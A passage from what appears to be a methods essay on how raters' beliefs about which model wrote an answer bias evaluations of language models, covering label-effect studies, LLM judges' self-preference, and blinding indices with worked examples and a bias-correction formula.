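| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between people who read an overstated description of the model and those who read an understated one was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease and 0.66 for intelligence. Most of the intelligence gap came from the understated group, as the overstated group rated intelligence only slightly higher than people who read an accurate description.

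One sentence in the description of the procedure casts some doubt on these figures, because it puts the first questionnaires before the page that introduced the model. If that order were correct, the page could not have caused the gap, and the whole interpretation would be wrong. The sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the questionnaires as measuring the page's effect, and a gap in intelligence ratings this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0009).

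After three tasks, people who had read about a better model had lowered their ratings, and people who had read about a worse one had raised theirs. Larger mismatches produced larger changes. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two groups narrowed but did not close.

They support this mainly with the average change in each group. They do not report the groups' average ratings after use or test whether the remaining gap could be due to chance, so it is uncertain how much of the initial impression lasted. If some did, it lasted even though two-thirds of the overstated group used the weakest model in its family and two-thirds of the understated group used the strongest.

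GPT-5 scored the work people produced with the models. A more capable model predicted a higher score (standardized coefficient 0.44, p = 0.0006), but the model's description had no clear effect (0.14, p = 0.276). So when two groups rated the same model differently, better work by the group with higher expectations could not explain the difference.

Morabito and colleagues also found that changes in a person's opinion of the model were predicted by whether it met their expectations and how much confidence they had gained in working with it, but not by the quality of their work. They base their claim that users rate "the pitch" on this finding, but the quality scores were noisy, which makes any real link between quality and opinion look weaker. Across the tasks, GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, roughly as well as the raters agreed with each other.

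### What this means for a comparison of fixed answers

Participants in Morabito and colleagues' experiment learned the supposed identity of their model from a page showing its name and scores. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people are told how capable a model is, but does not test whether they would form the same belief from its style. Morabito and colleagues link the two situations by noting that anonymity hides a model only if users cannot identify it from its output.

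The participants also rated a model after a long interaction, whereas a rater in a typical blind comparison chooses between two finished answers. During an interaction, beliefs can also affect ratings by changing the conversation. On the acronym task, people who had read about a better model sent more and shorter messages. Their final acronyms were also closer to the model's own wording, with an average similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 in the understated group.

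On a site such as LM Arena, where voters write their own prompts, a voter who thinks they recognize a weak model might give up early or ask it an easier question. In a study with fixed answers, raters' beliefs can only affect how they read and score the text.

Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, removed the interaction by having people judge suggestions of equal quality. In two experiments with 1,260 participants in total, they used introductory statements to raise or lower expectations. Higher expectations led to more favorable ratings, and the distortion grew as expectations diverged from actual performance. This suggests that expectations can affect ratings even when they cannot affect the work itself.

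### Physicians who rated answers with and without model names

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* compared blinded and unblinded physician assessments and found no such effect. In the first stage, five physicians each put five difficult cases from their own practice to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot. They could ask up to ten questions per case, knew which model was answering, and rated the final answers. In the second stage, researchers prepared four answers to each of five cases per physician, three from the same models and one from a person who had searched the literature without AI. They gave all the answers a similar layout, length and language style, and the physicians rated them without knowing the source.

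The main comparison was between the 75 model answers in each stage. The median rating was 4.0 out of 5 in both (p = 0.90), and none of the eight individual qualities differed significantly. The researchers had expected physicians to be more satisfied with answers they had obtained themselves.

The comparison between stages does not show that knowing the source had no effect, because the answers also differed. Only the blinded answers had a common format. The cases may have differed too, since the methods section describes a new set for the second stage, although a figure caption describes the same set. In the unblinded stage, 99% of the citations were relevant, compared with 86% in the blinded stage. Better answers in the unblinded stage could have offset a bias against the models, though better citations probably did not, because satisfaction did not track citation quality.

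The study was also small. The researchers calculated that, with 25 matched pairs, they could reliably detect a difference of 0.52 points if ratings varied widely or 0.26 if they varied little. They used three model answers per case to increase sensitivity, but all the ratings came from five people. The study could easily have missed a gap of 0.25 points, the size Morabito and colleagues found before use on their five-point scale.

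The order of the stages is also a problem, because every physician read answers labeled with the models' names in the first stage and could have learned their styles before the blind stage. The common format may have prevented recognition, but the study did not measure recognition by having physicians guess the source of each answer.

In the blinded stage, physicians rated the human answers higher than the models' for reliability, new information and clarity, although the median overall score was 4.0 for both. The physicians knew that one of the four answers was human. The human answers may have been better, or the physicians may have recognized them and rated them more generously.

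### What raters might expect of an aligned model

None of these experiments told raters that an answer came from an "aligned", "safety-trained" or "RLHF" model. Raters who associate preference training with progress may expect such a model's answers to be safer, more honest and more capable, while others may expect evasion, flattery and lectures.

Raters can interpret the same answer differently depending on what they believe about its source. Suppose someone asks whether they can take two medicines together, and the answer explains the main risk and recommends checking with a pharmacist. A rater who expects a careful model may think the answer shows good judgment, while one who expects an evasive model may think it avoids the question. Opening with praise for the user's question can likewise seem considerate or ingratiating. Because these features are open to interpretation, a belief about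 the source could affect how raters judge them more than it affects whether they notice a wrong date.

The direction of the bias may also depend on what the researcher asks. A rater who thinks preference training makes a model cautious could give it higher scores for safety and lower scores for helpfulness. If the rater makes only a single overall choice, the outcome depends on which quality they give more weight.

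Different groups of raters may be biased in opposite directions. If half of them favor the version they believe is aligned and the other half penalize it by the same amount, the average bias is about zero, even though each rater's judgment is distorted. The win rate would then depend on which raters the researcher happened to recruit.

High expectations can also lower a model's ratings. On the acronym task, Morabito and colleagues' participants rated whether the model had met their expectations, from 1 (fell short) to 3 (exceeded them). The average was 2.06 among those who had read about a better model and 2.37 among those who had read about a worse one. Most of the second group were using stronger models, which explains part of this difference. But people who expect more are also easier to disappoint, and asking them about their expectations prompts them to report that disappointment. Raters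 asked only about quality may instead give ratings closer to what they expected.

Among these studies, the closest test of an "aligned" label used household products. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a colored label, like the traffic-light labels on food, that rated their AI's trustworthiness from low to high. Higher ratings increased people's trust, their willingness to use the product, and the price they thought it was worth. People evaluated unlabeled products about the same as those with a medium rating.

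This makes it plausible that a label promising safety would raise trust in a language model. But Pfeuffer's participants saw only the label and an advertisement. A rater who sees a complete answer can check the promise against it, so the label may have less effect.

Some of the findings about other labels should carry over to before-and-after comparisons:

- Beliefs about the source can change ratings of identical text, and by enough to reverse which text wins.
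- A belief that one model is newer or more capable probably raises its ratings. Raters may well apply this belief to the preference-trained version, just as Wang and colleagues' readers assumed that better text came from a newer model.

The preference for human writers is a poorer guide to how raters compare two model-written answers. If raters know that both answers came from a model, that preference favors neither, but a dislike of machine-sounding prose could still count against the one that sounds more like a chatbot. Pairwise experiments such as Zhu and colleagues' cannot separate these two attitudes, because every vote for the text labeled human is also a vote against the one labeled AI.

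The size of the label effects also does not carry over to raters who recognize a preference-trained model's output. "Human" and "AI" are familiar categories that many people have strong feelings about, while few people outside the field have any opinion about DPO. An explicit label also leaves raters with less doubt about the source than an impression from a few bold headings.

A developer could test how raters' beliefs about which checkpoint wrote an answer affect their ratings. The developer would collect answers from both checkpoints to a few hundred prompts and randomly label them "before preference training" and "after preference training", so that the labels were wrong for half the labeled pairs. Another group of raters would see no labels. Raters would judge accuracy, helpfulness and tone separately, because the bias may run in different directions. Before rating, they would also answer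 a few questions about what they expect preference training to do, much as Morabito and colleagues propose measuring expectations alongside any user rating.

The labels would have to use language the raters understand. For clinicians, "the version further trained on human feedback" might be clearer than "the RLHF version", but it could also sound like an endorsement. Testing two or three wordings would show whether the result depends on the phrase. False labels deceive raters, so the developer would need to tell them the truth afterwards, as Morabito and colleagues did.

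### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to choose between answers because it is cheaper and faster than a panel of people. Source labels affect these models' choices too. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as it moved people's. The bias remained when the labels read "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and even when they named "an award-winning AI" as the author. When 14 models judged passages written by all 14, the effect was 25.8 points, so it was not limited to GPT-4's writing.

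Sun, Wu and colleagues likewise found in *Label Effects* that both people and model judges trusted the same information more when it was labeled as written by a person. The size of the effect seems to vary with the material. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6 in one set of comparisons, and by 16 and 22 points in another.

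A judge's written explanation is a poor way to detect whether beliefs about the source affected the rating. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges most favored answers labeled as an expert's, followed by those labeled as a person's, a language model's, and of unknown origin. The judges almost never mentioned the label in their explanations.

These experiments varied broad categories of author. The names of particular models may also matter. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists sensitivity to visible model names as a possible bias of model judges. Morabito and colleagues found that their introductory page shifted people's impressions, but they consider it less clear whether naming the model behind an answer shifts a judge's scores in the same way.

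Even if a developer leaves names out, a judge may still recognize its own company's style, as the strongest models in Desai and colleagues' study did. When both answers come from that company, this recognition would not by itself favor either one. It could affect the ratings if the reference is a base model whose text shows little of that style.

This has led to a concern about self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. Measuring it requires an outside standard of quality, because the judge's answers may really be better. Morabito and colleagues had human ratings as a standard for a sample of their participants' work, which GPT-5 had also scored.

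GPT-5 rated all the work higher than the human raters did, especially work produced with GPT models. It gave these pieces an average of 3.85, compared with 3.52 from people. For work produced with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The gap was 0.18 points larger for GPT models (p = 0.07), which is weak evidence of a bias toward its own family. The pieces were also partly the participants' own work, and most of those produced with GPT models used versions older than GPT-5.

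GPT-5's instructions did not name the model behind each piece. If GPT-5 did favor its own family, it may have recognized the family's style and rewarded it. It may also have favored those pieces without recognizing their source, because the training that shapes how a model writes may also shape how it rates writing. Only the first explanation is an expectation effect, but both predict the same scores.

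Telling a judge who wrote each answer does not show whether it recognized the source in a blind comparison. In *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Kothari and Gupta (2025) had GPT-4o choose between two answers blind, then told it which one GPT-4 had written and asked it to choose again. A changed choice would suggest that the judge responds to the label, but GPT-4o may already have recognized GPT-4's answer the first time, and that recognition may have influenced its first choice.

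A better test would change a judge's ability to recognize its own answers and check whether its self-preference also changed. For example, a researcher could train one copy of the judge to identify its own text and another on an unrelated task of similar difficulty, then have both judge the same unlabeled pairs. If recognition causes self-preference, the first copy should favor its own answers more than the second does. Neither Morabito and colleagues nor Kothari and Gupta ran such a test, so their results don't show whether recognition causes self-preference.

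## Measuring whether the blind held

The simplest way to learn whether raters know which version wrote each answer is to ask them. Drug researchers sometimes ask patients, or the staff who assess them, which treatment they think each patient received, and summarize the replies in a number called a blinding index. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, point out that most trials skip this step.

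The same method can be applied to language models. Each patient in a trial belongs to an arm, the group that receives one treatment. For language models, the equivalent of the arm is the source of an output, either the preference-trained model or its reference model. For each output, a rater answers "preference-trained", "reference" or "don't know". Suppose raters read 200 outputs from each model and answer as follows.

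| Source of the output | Guessed preference-trained | Guessed reference | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained | 130 | 30 | 40 |
| Reference | 50 | 110 | 40 |

The raters were right 240 times and wrong 80 times, so they clearly knew something. The estimate of how much they knew depends on which of three indices the researcher uses.

### Three blinding indices

The Bang index, from 2004, gives each source its own value:

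Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers about that source

The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. Zero means there are equally many right and wrong guesses. A "don't know" answer adds only to the denominator, so it pulls the index toward zero. In the example, the index is (130 − 30) / 200 = 0.50 for the preference-trained outputs and (110 − 50) / 200 = 0.30 for the reference outputs. Their sum, 0.80, describes the study as a whole.

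Petroff and colleagues proposed the Simple index in 2024. It compares how often raters give the same answer about the two sources:

Simple index = share of preference-trained outputs guessed "preference-trained" − share of reference outputs guessed "preference-trained"

The Simple index also runs from −1 to 1, with zero for a perfect blind. Petroff and colleagues intended it for questionnaires that don't offer "don't know" as an answer. If raters had that option, a researcher can drop those answers, which gives 130/160 − 50/160 = 0.50 here. Petroff and colleagues instead recommend dividing them equally between the two guesses, which gives 150/200 − 70/200 = 0.40. A study that reports a Simple index should specify how it handled "don't know" answers.

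The James index, from 1996, is the oldest and runs in the other direction, so that a higher value means a better blind:

James index = ½ × [1 + d + (1 − d) × (w − e) / e]

Here d is the share of all answers that are "don't know". Among the guesses that name a source, w is the share that are wrong, and e is the share that would be wrong if the guesses had nothing to do with the source. In the example, d is 80/400 = 0.2, w is 80/320 = 0.25 and e is 0.5, so the index is ½ × [1 + 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.5)] = 0.40.

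*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares the three indices and lists the cutoffs researchers use to declare a blind successful.

| Index | Range | Perfect blind | Effect of "don't know" | Usual cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | 0 to 1 | 1 | Raises the index toward 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Bang | −1 to 1 for each source | 0 | Pulls the index toward 0 | Within ±0.2, or more loosely ±0.3 |
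| Simple | −1 to 1 | 0 | Not offered, or dropped or divided equally | None yet |

The James index reaches 1 only if every rater answers "don't know" or every guess is wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5. When raters name a source equally often for both versions, as they do here, the index equals the share of answers that are not correct, which is 160 out of 400. This is why, in Petroff and colleagues' examples, the index is 0.5 both when half the guesses are right and half are wrong, and when half the answers are right and the other half are "don't know". In the second case, every rater who named a source got it right.

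Negative values of the other two indices can also mean that the blind failed. If nearly every guess is wrong, raters can tell the outputs apart but have attached the labels the wrong way round. Arandjelović (2012), in *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, makes this point about drug trials, where patients who have side effects and get worse on the treatment may conclude that they are in the control group. Raters who believe that preference training makes answers shorter could make the same kind of mistake, and their expectations would then favor or penalize the wrong version.

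Arandjelović also objects to the cutoffs, because no principle determines where they should lie and a single answer can decide the verdict. In the example, the reference outputs have a Bang index of exactly 0.30, and one rater switching from "reference" to "don't know" would bring it to 0.295, just inside the looser limit. An index also measures only what raters believed, so a correct guess does not show that the belief changed the rating.

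### Beliefs that don't depend on the source

Suppose that raters in another study answer in the same way about both versions.

| Source of the output | Guessed preference-trained | Guessed reference | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained | 150 | 30 | 20 |
| Reference | 150 | 30 | 20 |

The Bang index is now 0.60 for the preference-trained outputs and −0.60 for the reference outputs. The raters gave the same mix of answers for both versions, perhaps because any fluent answer sounded to them like a fully trained chatbot. A researcher who had collected guesses only for the preference-trained version would wrongly conclude that the blind had failed badly. The sum of the Bang indices is 0, the Simple index is 0, and the James index is 0.55, which indicates slightly better blinding than random guessing would.

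Petroff and colleagues argue that this is a successful blind, because blinding requires only that people in both arms hold the same beliefs, even if those beliefs lean heavily toward one arm. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyze a real acupuncture trial with this pattern. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture thought they had, and so did 19 of the 21 who received the sham version. The Bang indices are 1 and −0.81, respectively, while the Simple index is only 0.10.

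When both versions have the same number of outputs, the two Bang indices can be used to separate knowledge from this kind of leaning. Half their sum equals the Simple index with the "don't know" answers divided equally, and it measures how well raters tell the sources apart. The index for the preference-trained outputs minus the index for the reference outputs measures how much raters lean toward answering "preference-trained". In the first study, half the sum is 0.40 and the difference is 0.20, so the raters could often tell the sources apart and leaned slightly. In the second, half the sum is 0 and the difference is 1.20. The higher Bang index for the preference-trained outputs in the first study therefore doesn't show that their style was easier to recognize, because raters may just have answered "preference-trained" more readily.

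For a before-and-after comparison, the Simple index or the sum of the Bang indices is the better main figure to report, because raters' expectations systematically favor one version only if their beliefs differ by source. The separate Bang values are still worth reporting because they show when raters assume the same source for both versions, which the combined figure does not show.

### The trouble with "don't know"

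When two raters are equally unsure, one may guess and the other may answer "don't know." The James index counts "don't know" as a sincere answer and a sign of a good blind. Arandjelović describes the opposing view of Bang and colleagues, that people may choose it to appear balanced or to please whoever is asking.

Petroff and colleagues have some evidence that how people answer depends on more than what they know. In a trial of a heart procedure, patients at each hospital said right after the real or sham procedure which they thought they had received. At one site, 8 of 28 (29%) answered "don't know", compared with 52 of 72 (72%) at another. They attribute the gap to how staff and patients interacted, though the patients at the second site may also have known less.

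Such a difference can change whether a blind is judged to have held. If stricter instructions led raters in the first worked table to replace half of their guesses, right and wrong alike, with "don't know", the counts would become 65, 15 and 120 for the preference-trained outputs and 25, 55 and 120 for the reference outputs. The James index would rise from 0.40 to 0.70, well above the cutoff. The Bang indices would halve to 0.25 and 0.15, which meet the looser cutoff. The texts and the raters' ability to recognize them would be the same as before, and the Simple index, if it leaves out the "don't know" answers, would still be 0.50.

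Leaving out "don't know" answers can mislead in the other direction. If raters identify 15 of 100 outputs from each version correctly and answer "don't know" for the other 85, the Simple index without those answers is 1, its worst possible value. Dividing them equally between correct and incorrect guesses gives 0.15, which more fairly describes a study where raters mostly had no idea.

One solution is to remove the "don't know" option. Petroff and colleagues recommend this and expect people with no idea to pick at random, though they acknowledge that some may refuse to answer, which would create missing data. Another solution is to press people who answer "don't know" to guess, as researchers did in a cholesterol drug trial from 1994, whose counts Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reproduce. Of those who then guessed, 48% of the drug group and 44% of the placebo group said they were taking the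 drug. Among people who had named a treatment the first time, the figures were 77% and 48%. So most people who answered "don't know" in that trial seem to have really not known.

For ratings of language models, it would probably be most informative to require a guess and then ask raters how confident they are. The researcher could then calculate the index for all guesses and again for the confident ones. Stated confidence may be unreliable, however. Petroff and colleagues also asked their patients whether their answer rested on definite information or an assumption, and some patients counted guesses as information.

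### Pairs, several models and repeated guesses

In a pairwise comparison, the rater can guess which of the two answers came from the preference-trained version. If p is the share of guesses that are right, the index is

2p − 1

The blinding index is twice the raters' accuracy at guessing which answer came from the preference-trained version, minus one. It is 0 at chance, 1 when every guess is right, and 0.24 when accuracy is 62%. If raters may answer "don't know", the equivalent is right guesses minus wrong guesses, divided by the number of pairs. A general tendency to guess "preference-trained" can't distort the index, because exactly one answer in each pair came from that version and the rater has to choose. A habit of picking the left-hand answer also cancels out if each version appears on the left equally often.

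With several models, chance is lower. For k equally likely candidates, a natural extension is

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which equals 2p − 1 when k is 2. The James index can also handle more than two sources, but the Bang and Simple indices were designed for two. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues had to merge two arms of a three-arm trial to calculate them, and Petroff and colleagues see no easy way to generalize theirs.

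A single figure for several models can also hide that raters recognize only one of them. A researcher can check by calculating the Simple index for each model, which is the share of its own outputs that raters correctly attribute to it minus the share of other models' outputs that they mistakenly attribute to it. If the index is 0.60 for one model and near zero for the rest, only comparisons involving that model are in serious doubt.

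Getting a precise estimate is a bigger practical problem than choosing an index. Even if every guess were independent, a researcher would need about 385 guesses on pairs to estimate the index to within 0.10 either way. In practice, more are needed because the same few raters make many guesses each, and several raters may guess about the same prompt. A rater who recognizes the style will be right repeatedly, and all raters will find it easy to guess when one version answers a prompt with a long bulleted list and the other with a plain paragraph.

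Suppose 8 raters each guess on 50 pairs and are right 60% of the time overall, for an index of 0.20. Treating the 400 guesses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.30. Now suppose that whether a guess is right correlates at just 0.05 between guesses by the same rater. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

and the interval widens to between 0.02 and 0.38. With only 8 raters, even this is somewhat too narrow. A researcher can allow for both kinds of dependence by resampling raters and prompts many times and recalculating the index, or by fitting a logistic regression with random effects for both. Neither method can do much for a study with three raters, whose results mainly describe those three people.

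Individual results also help detect raters who sort the answers well but swap the labels, whose errors can cancel out other raters' correct guesses in the average. If raters guess at random on 20 pairs each, their individual indices should have a standard deviation of about 0.22. If half the raters are right 90% of the time and half are right 10% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.8.

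A second question doesn't use the labels. The rater sees two answers to different prompts and judges whether the same version wrote both. The score is the share of same-version pairs that raters call "same" minus the share of mixed pairs that they call "same". It is again zero when raters can't tell the versions apart.

### How and when to ask

The question has to describe the difference in terms that raters understand. Raters who don't know what "preference-trained" means may guess at random even if they can tell the two styles apart. Vollmer and colleagues could simply ask about access to the guideline. Here, researchers could explain that both versions come from the same model but one had further training on people's judgments of which answers are better, then ask raters to guess which version wrote the answer. They shouldn't suggest how the training affects style, because this would teach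 raters what to look for.

Deciding when to ask raters to guess the source is harder, because the question can influence the rating and the rating can influence the guess. If raters guess before they rate, the question prompts them to look for clues, and they then rate the answer with an opinion about who wrote it. The check may therefore unblind a study that had been blind.

If raters guess which version wrote an answer after they rate it, the rating may shape the guess. A rater who has just praised an answer may infer that the better version wrote it, as Wang and colleagues' readers did. Asking after every rating also primes raters to think about which version wrote the next answer. Collecting all the guesses at the end of the study avoids this, but by then raters may recognize a style they had not noticed when they rated the first answers.

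Medical researchers disagree for a similar reason about when to ask patients which treatment they think they received. A patient asked at the end of a trial may infer the treatment from having recovered, even if the blinding was sound. One response is to ask near the beginning, but Arandjelović objects that patients would not yet have encountered whatever might reveal the treatment. Petroff and colleagues favor asking late enough for a leak of information to have occurred, but before the treatment has had a noticeable effect. Ratings of text have no such interval, because a rater encounters an answer's style and quality in the same reading.

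In a 2023 trial by He, Kwan and colleagues, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists checked measurements of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Each initial measurement came from either an AI system or a sonographer, a technician who performs ultrasound scans. After reviewing each scan, the cardiologist guessed whether the AI or the sonographer had made the initial measurement.

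The verdicts may have influenced the guesses. Cardiologists had changed the AI's measurements by an average of 1.85 percentage points when they were unsure of the source, compared with 3.64 points when they guessed "AI" and 3.38 when they guessed "sonographer". Those who found little to correct may have had nothing to base a guess on. But poor images could also have produced both larger corrections and more clues to the source, so the pattern doesn't prove that the verdicts influenced the guesses.

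*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order and had radiologists guess the source before making their diagnosis. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and uncertain in 48.3%. The reported Bang indices are 0.007 and −0.031. One sign is probably wrong, because right guesses outnumbered wrong ones and the two indices should average about 0.019. Either way, the radiologists had almost no idea of the source. The cardiologists did slightly better, but the two trials differed in too many other ways for this to show an effect of timing.

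A separate panel avoids both problems. The researcher recruits people with the same background as the raters and has them read the same outputs under the same conditions, but guess the source instead of rating. Their guesses can't affect the ratings, and they don't rate the outputs before guessing. Panel members may still privately prefer one answer and infer the source from that. They may also identify the source more often than the raters would, because they are reading only to identify it.

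The main drawback of having people other than the raters do the guessing is that the researcher no longer knows what each rater believed, and so can't compare the ratings of people who guessed right with those of people who guessed wrong. A reasonable compromise is to randomly assign most people to rate and the rest only to guess, then have the raters guess on a sample of answers after they have submitted all their scores.

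### Checks that found a failure

The blind failed most clearly in Vollmer and colleagues' study. The experts were right in 98.5% of their 1,498 guesses, which gives an index of 0.97. The choice of index makes no practical difference here, because the experts made at most 23 errors. Even if all of them were on answers from the same condition, the Bang index for that condition would still be about 0.94.

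Deleting the citations left other strong clues in place. Answers written with the guideline averaged 264 words, and those written without it averaged 484. When the same model answered the same question both ways, the guideline answer was longer in only 4% of 250 pairs. Experts who noticed that guideline answers tended to be short could have identified most of them from length alone.

In the first round of scoring, the experts also saw each answer beside a reference answer from the guideline. If they could see the reference answers when they guessed, they only needed to check how closely each answer matched. Raters in an ordinary preference comparison have no reference answers, so the 98.5% may overstate how often experts would recognize a better-informed model without them.

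Vollmer and colleagues had planned the check in advance, and because of it they no longer based causal claims on the experts' ratings. They relied mainly on measures calculated from the retrieval system's logs, such as whether the passages it found included the relevant part of the guideline, and secondarily on a language model's judgments of whether each answer contained false or invented claims. They treated graded scores, from both the model and the experts, as supporting evidence only. They also rightly warn that the experts' close agreement does not make their ratings more reliable, since raters who share an expectation will agree.

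Their evidence linking the failed blind to a rise in the experts' scores is weaker. The accuracy score for the chatbot with guideline access rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second, which they consider consistent with expectation bias. But the average over all 650 answers in the second round was 4.41. The models without guideline access had scored between 2.54 and 2.86 in the first round, so their scores must have risen a good deal as well. A general change in how the experts used the scale could explain these increases without any bias toward the guideline answers.

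A developer comparing two checkpoints could use the same approach when answers can be checked, for example by running code against a test. For tone or helpfulness, there is usually no log to use instead, so if the blind fails, the developer has only ratings whose meaning is uncertain.

### Checks that reported success

Ozcan and Allaf had much less data and reached the opposite conclusion. After scoring the answers, each of their three orthodontists saw 30 of them again and identified the source of each as Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini, or chose "unsure". Their accuracy scores were 42%, 38% and 47%, which become 0.13, 0.07 and 0.20 when adjusted for chance.

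Two of the three percentages, 42% and 38%, are impossible with 30 answers. Eleven right answers would give 37%, 12 would give 40%, and 13 would give 43%. The most likely explanation is that "unsure" answers were left out. For example, 11 out of 26 is 42%, and 11 out of 29 is 38%. The paper doesn't report the number of "unsure" answers, so readers can't recover the counts.

Even the full 30 guesses would have been too few to support the conclusion. A rater would have to get 16 right, or 53%, to differ significantly from one third. A rater who could identify the model half the time would score below 16 more often than not, and so would appear to be blind. Pooling the three raters gives about 38 right out of 90, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted index runs from −0.01 to 0.29. The data are consistent with either no recognition or a substantial amount.

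The uneven mix of models creates another difficulty. The raters had scored 120 answers each from Claude and GPT-4o but only 72 from Gemini, because Gemini's incomplete Turkish answers were excluded. If the sample had the same mix, a rater who always answered "Claude" would be right 38% of the time.

More importantly, overall accuracy could hide recognition of Gemini, whose long English answers stood out. Suppose raters recognized half of those 60 answers and guessed at random on everything else. Their overall accuracy would be only about 40%, within the range that Ozcan and Allaf observed. Yet recognition would matter most for these answers, which scored highest. A table of guesses for each model would have shown, at least roughly, whether raters recognized them.

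He and colleagues had far more data. Ten cardiologists made guesses about 3,495 scans. They were right on 32.3%, wrong on 24.2% and "unsure" about the rest. The counts give a Bang index of 0.07 for the AI's measurements and 0.09 for the sonographers'. (The paper's text swaps the two figures, but its own breakdown of the guesses supports this order.) The confidence interval lay entirely within ±0.2, so they could conclude that any recognition was slight.

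He and colleagues acknowledge that the blind was not perfect. Among the 1,975 guesses that named a source, 57.2% were right, and the simple index without the "unsure" answers is 0.14. The blind may have held as well as it did because the researchers matched the two kinds of measurement. The AI could trace the heart in every beat of a recording, but the researchers showed cardiologists only one beat, as a sonographer would normally provide.

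The next table puts these studies on one scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recognition. It also includes the check by Jiang and colleagues on five chatbots. The intervals treat every guess as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than they show.

| Study | Guesses | Chance | Accuracy | Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | 1,498 | 50% | 98.5% | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.98) |
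| He and colleagues, without "unsure" | 1,975 | 50% | 57.2% | 0.14 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Ozcan and Allaf, pooled | about 90 | 33% | about 42% | 0.13 (−0.01 to 0.29) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 40 | 20% | 27.5% | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.30) |

The estimates for the cardiologists and the orthodontists are almost the same, but only the cardiologists' result is precise enough to rule out much stronger recognition. Researchers often test whether accuracy differs significantly from chance. With few guesses, this test will nearly always find no significant difference, so a small sample makes it easier to conclude that the blind held. To claim that a blind held, a researcher should instead decide beforehand how large an index would be tolerable and collect enough guesses to show that the whole interval lies below it.

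### What authors are asked to report

Guidance for medical studies has begun to include such checks. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) introduces AQAT:RoB, a form for judging the risk of bias in studies where people evaluate language models' answers to questions. Under one of its nine items, which covers the blinding of evaluators, researchers should describe every measure they took to hide the source of the answers and provide information on "whether the intended blinding was effective". Because an answer's style can reveal its source, Ye and colleagues suggest asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI-generated answer.

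A reviewer using the form rates each item as low, high or unclear risk, and chooses "unclear" when the reporting is incomplete. A study that hides the models' names but doesn't report whether this worked would presumably get that rating. In a pilot, two reviewers independently assessed each of 16 studies and agreed on 86.1% of the ratings.

AQAT:RoB doesn't require a particular index, number of guesses or time to ask for them. The checks by Ozcan and Allaf and by He and colleagues would both satisfy its request for information, although one is far stronger evidence than the other. Its suggested question is about telling AI answers from human or other reference answers, so a developer comparing two checkpoints would have to adapt it.

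Muñoz Laguna and colleagues recommend choosing the main index before the study begins and giving more weight to estimates and confidence intervals than to cutoffs, which would fill part of this gap. They also report that authors often omit the counts needed to calculate any index and can't supply them on request. For a comparison of training stages, a developer could publish every guess with its true source, the rater, the prompt, the exact wording of the question and when the rater answered it. Anyone could then calculate all three indices and check whether a result near zero came from raters who had no idea of the source or from errors that cancelled out.

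## Estimating how far a failed blind shifts the result

When a blind fails and a developer has only the ratings, the next step is to estimate how much of the win rate comes from raters' beliefs about the source. This requires both the blinding index and a measure of how much recognizing the source changes raters' choices.

Take a pairwise comparison in which every rater forms a belief about which answer came from the preference-trained model. Let w be that model's win rate if beliefs had no influence, and p the share of beliefs that are right. Let d be the difference in its win probability between raters who believe its answer is the trained one and raters who believe it is the reference. If beliefs push equally hard in both directions, a right belief raises the win probability to w + d/2 and a wrong one lowers it to w − d/2. The observed win rate is then

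p(w + d/2) + (1 − p)(w − d/2) = w + (d/2)(2p − 1)

so that

bias = (d/2)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is the blinding index for pairs. If d is 10 points and p is 0.8, the bias is 5 × 0.6 = 3 points, and subtracting it from an observed win rate of 70% gives 67%. These values are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured d for a preference-trained model and its reference. The table gives the bias in percentage points for other values.

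| Belief effect d | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 points | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 20 points | 2.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 30 points | 3.0 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

If p is 0.5, the bias is zero no matter how strongly raters feel. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues similarly note that bias in a drug trial is often negligible when beliefs don't depend on which treatment people received.

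A researcher who doesn't know d can still calculate how large it would have to be to explain the whole result. If p is 0.8, d would have to be 67 points to turn a true tie into a 70% win rate. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, labeling texts "human" or "AI" moved choices by no more than 37 points, so belief alone probably doesn't explain a win rate that high. Turning a tie into a 55% win rate would take a d of only 17 points, not far above the 13.7 that Haverals and Martin found for literary passages.

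### What the formula assumes

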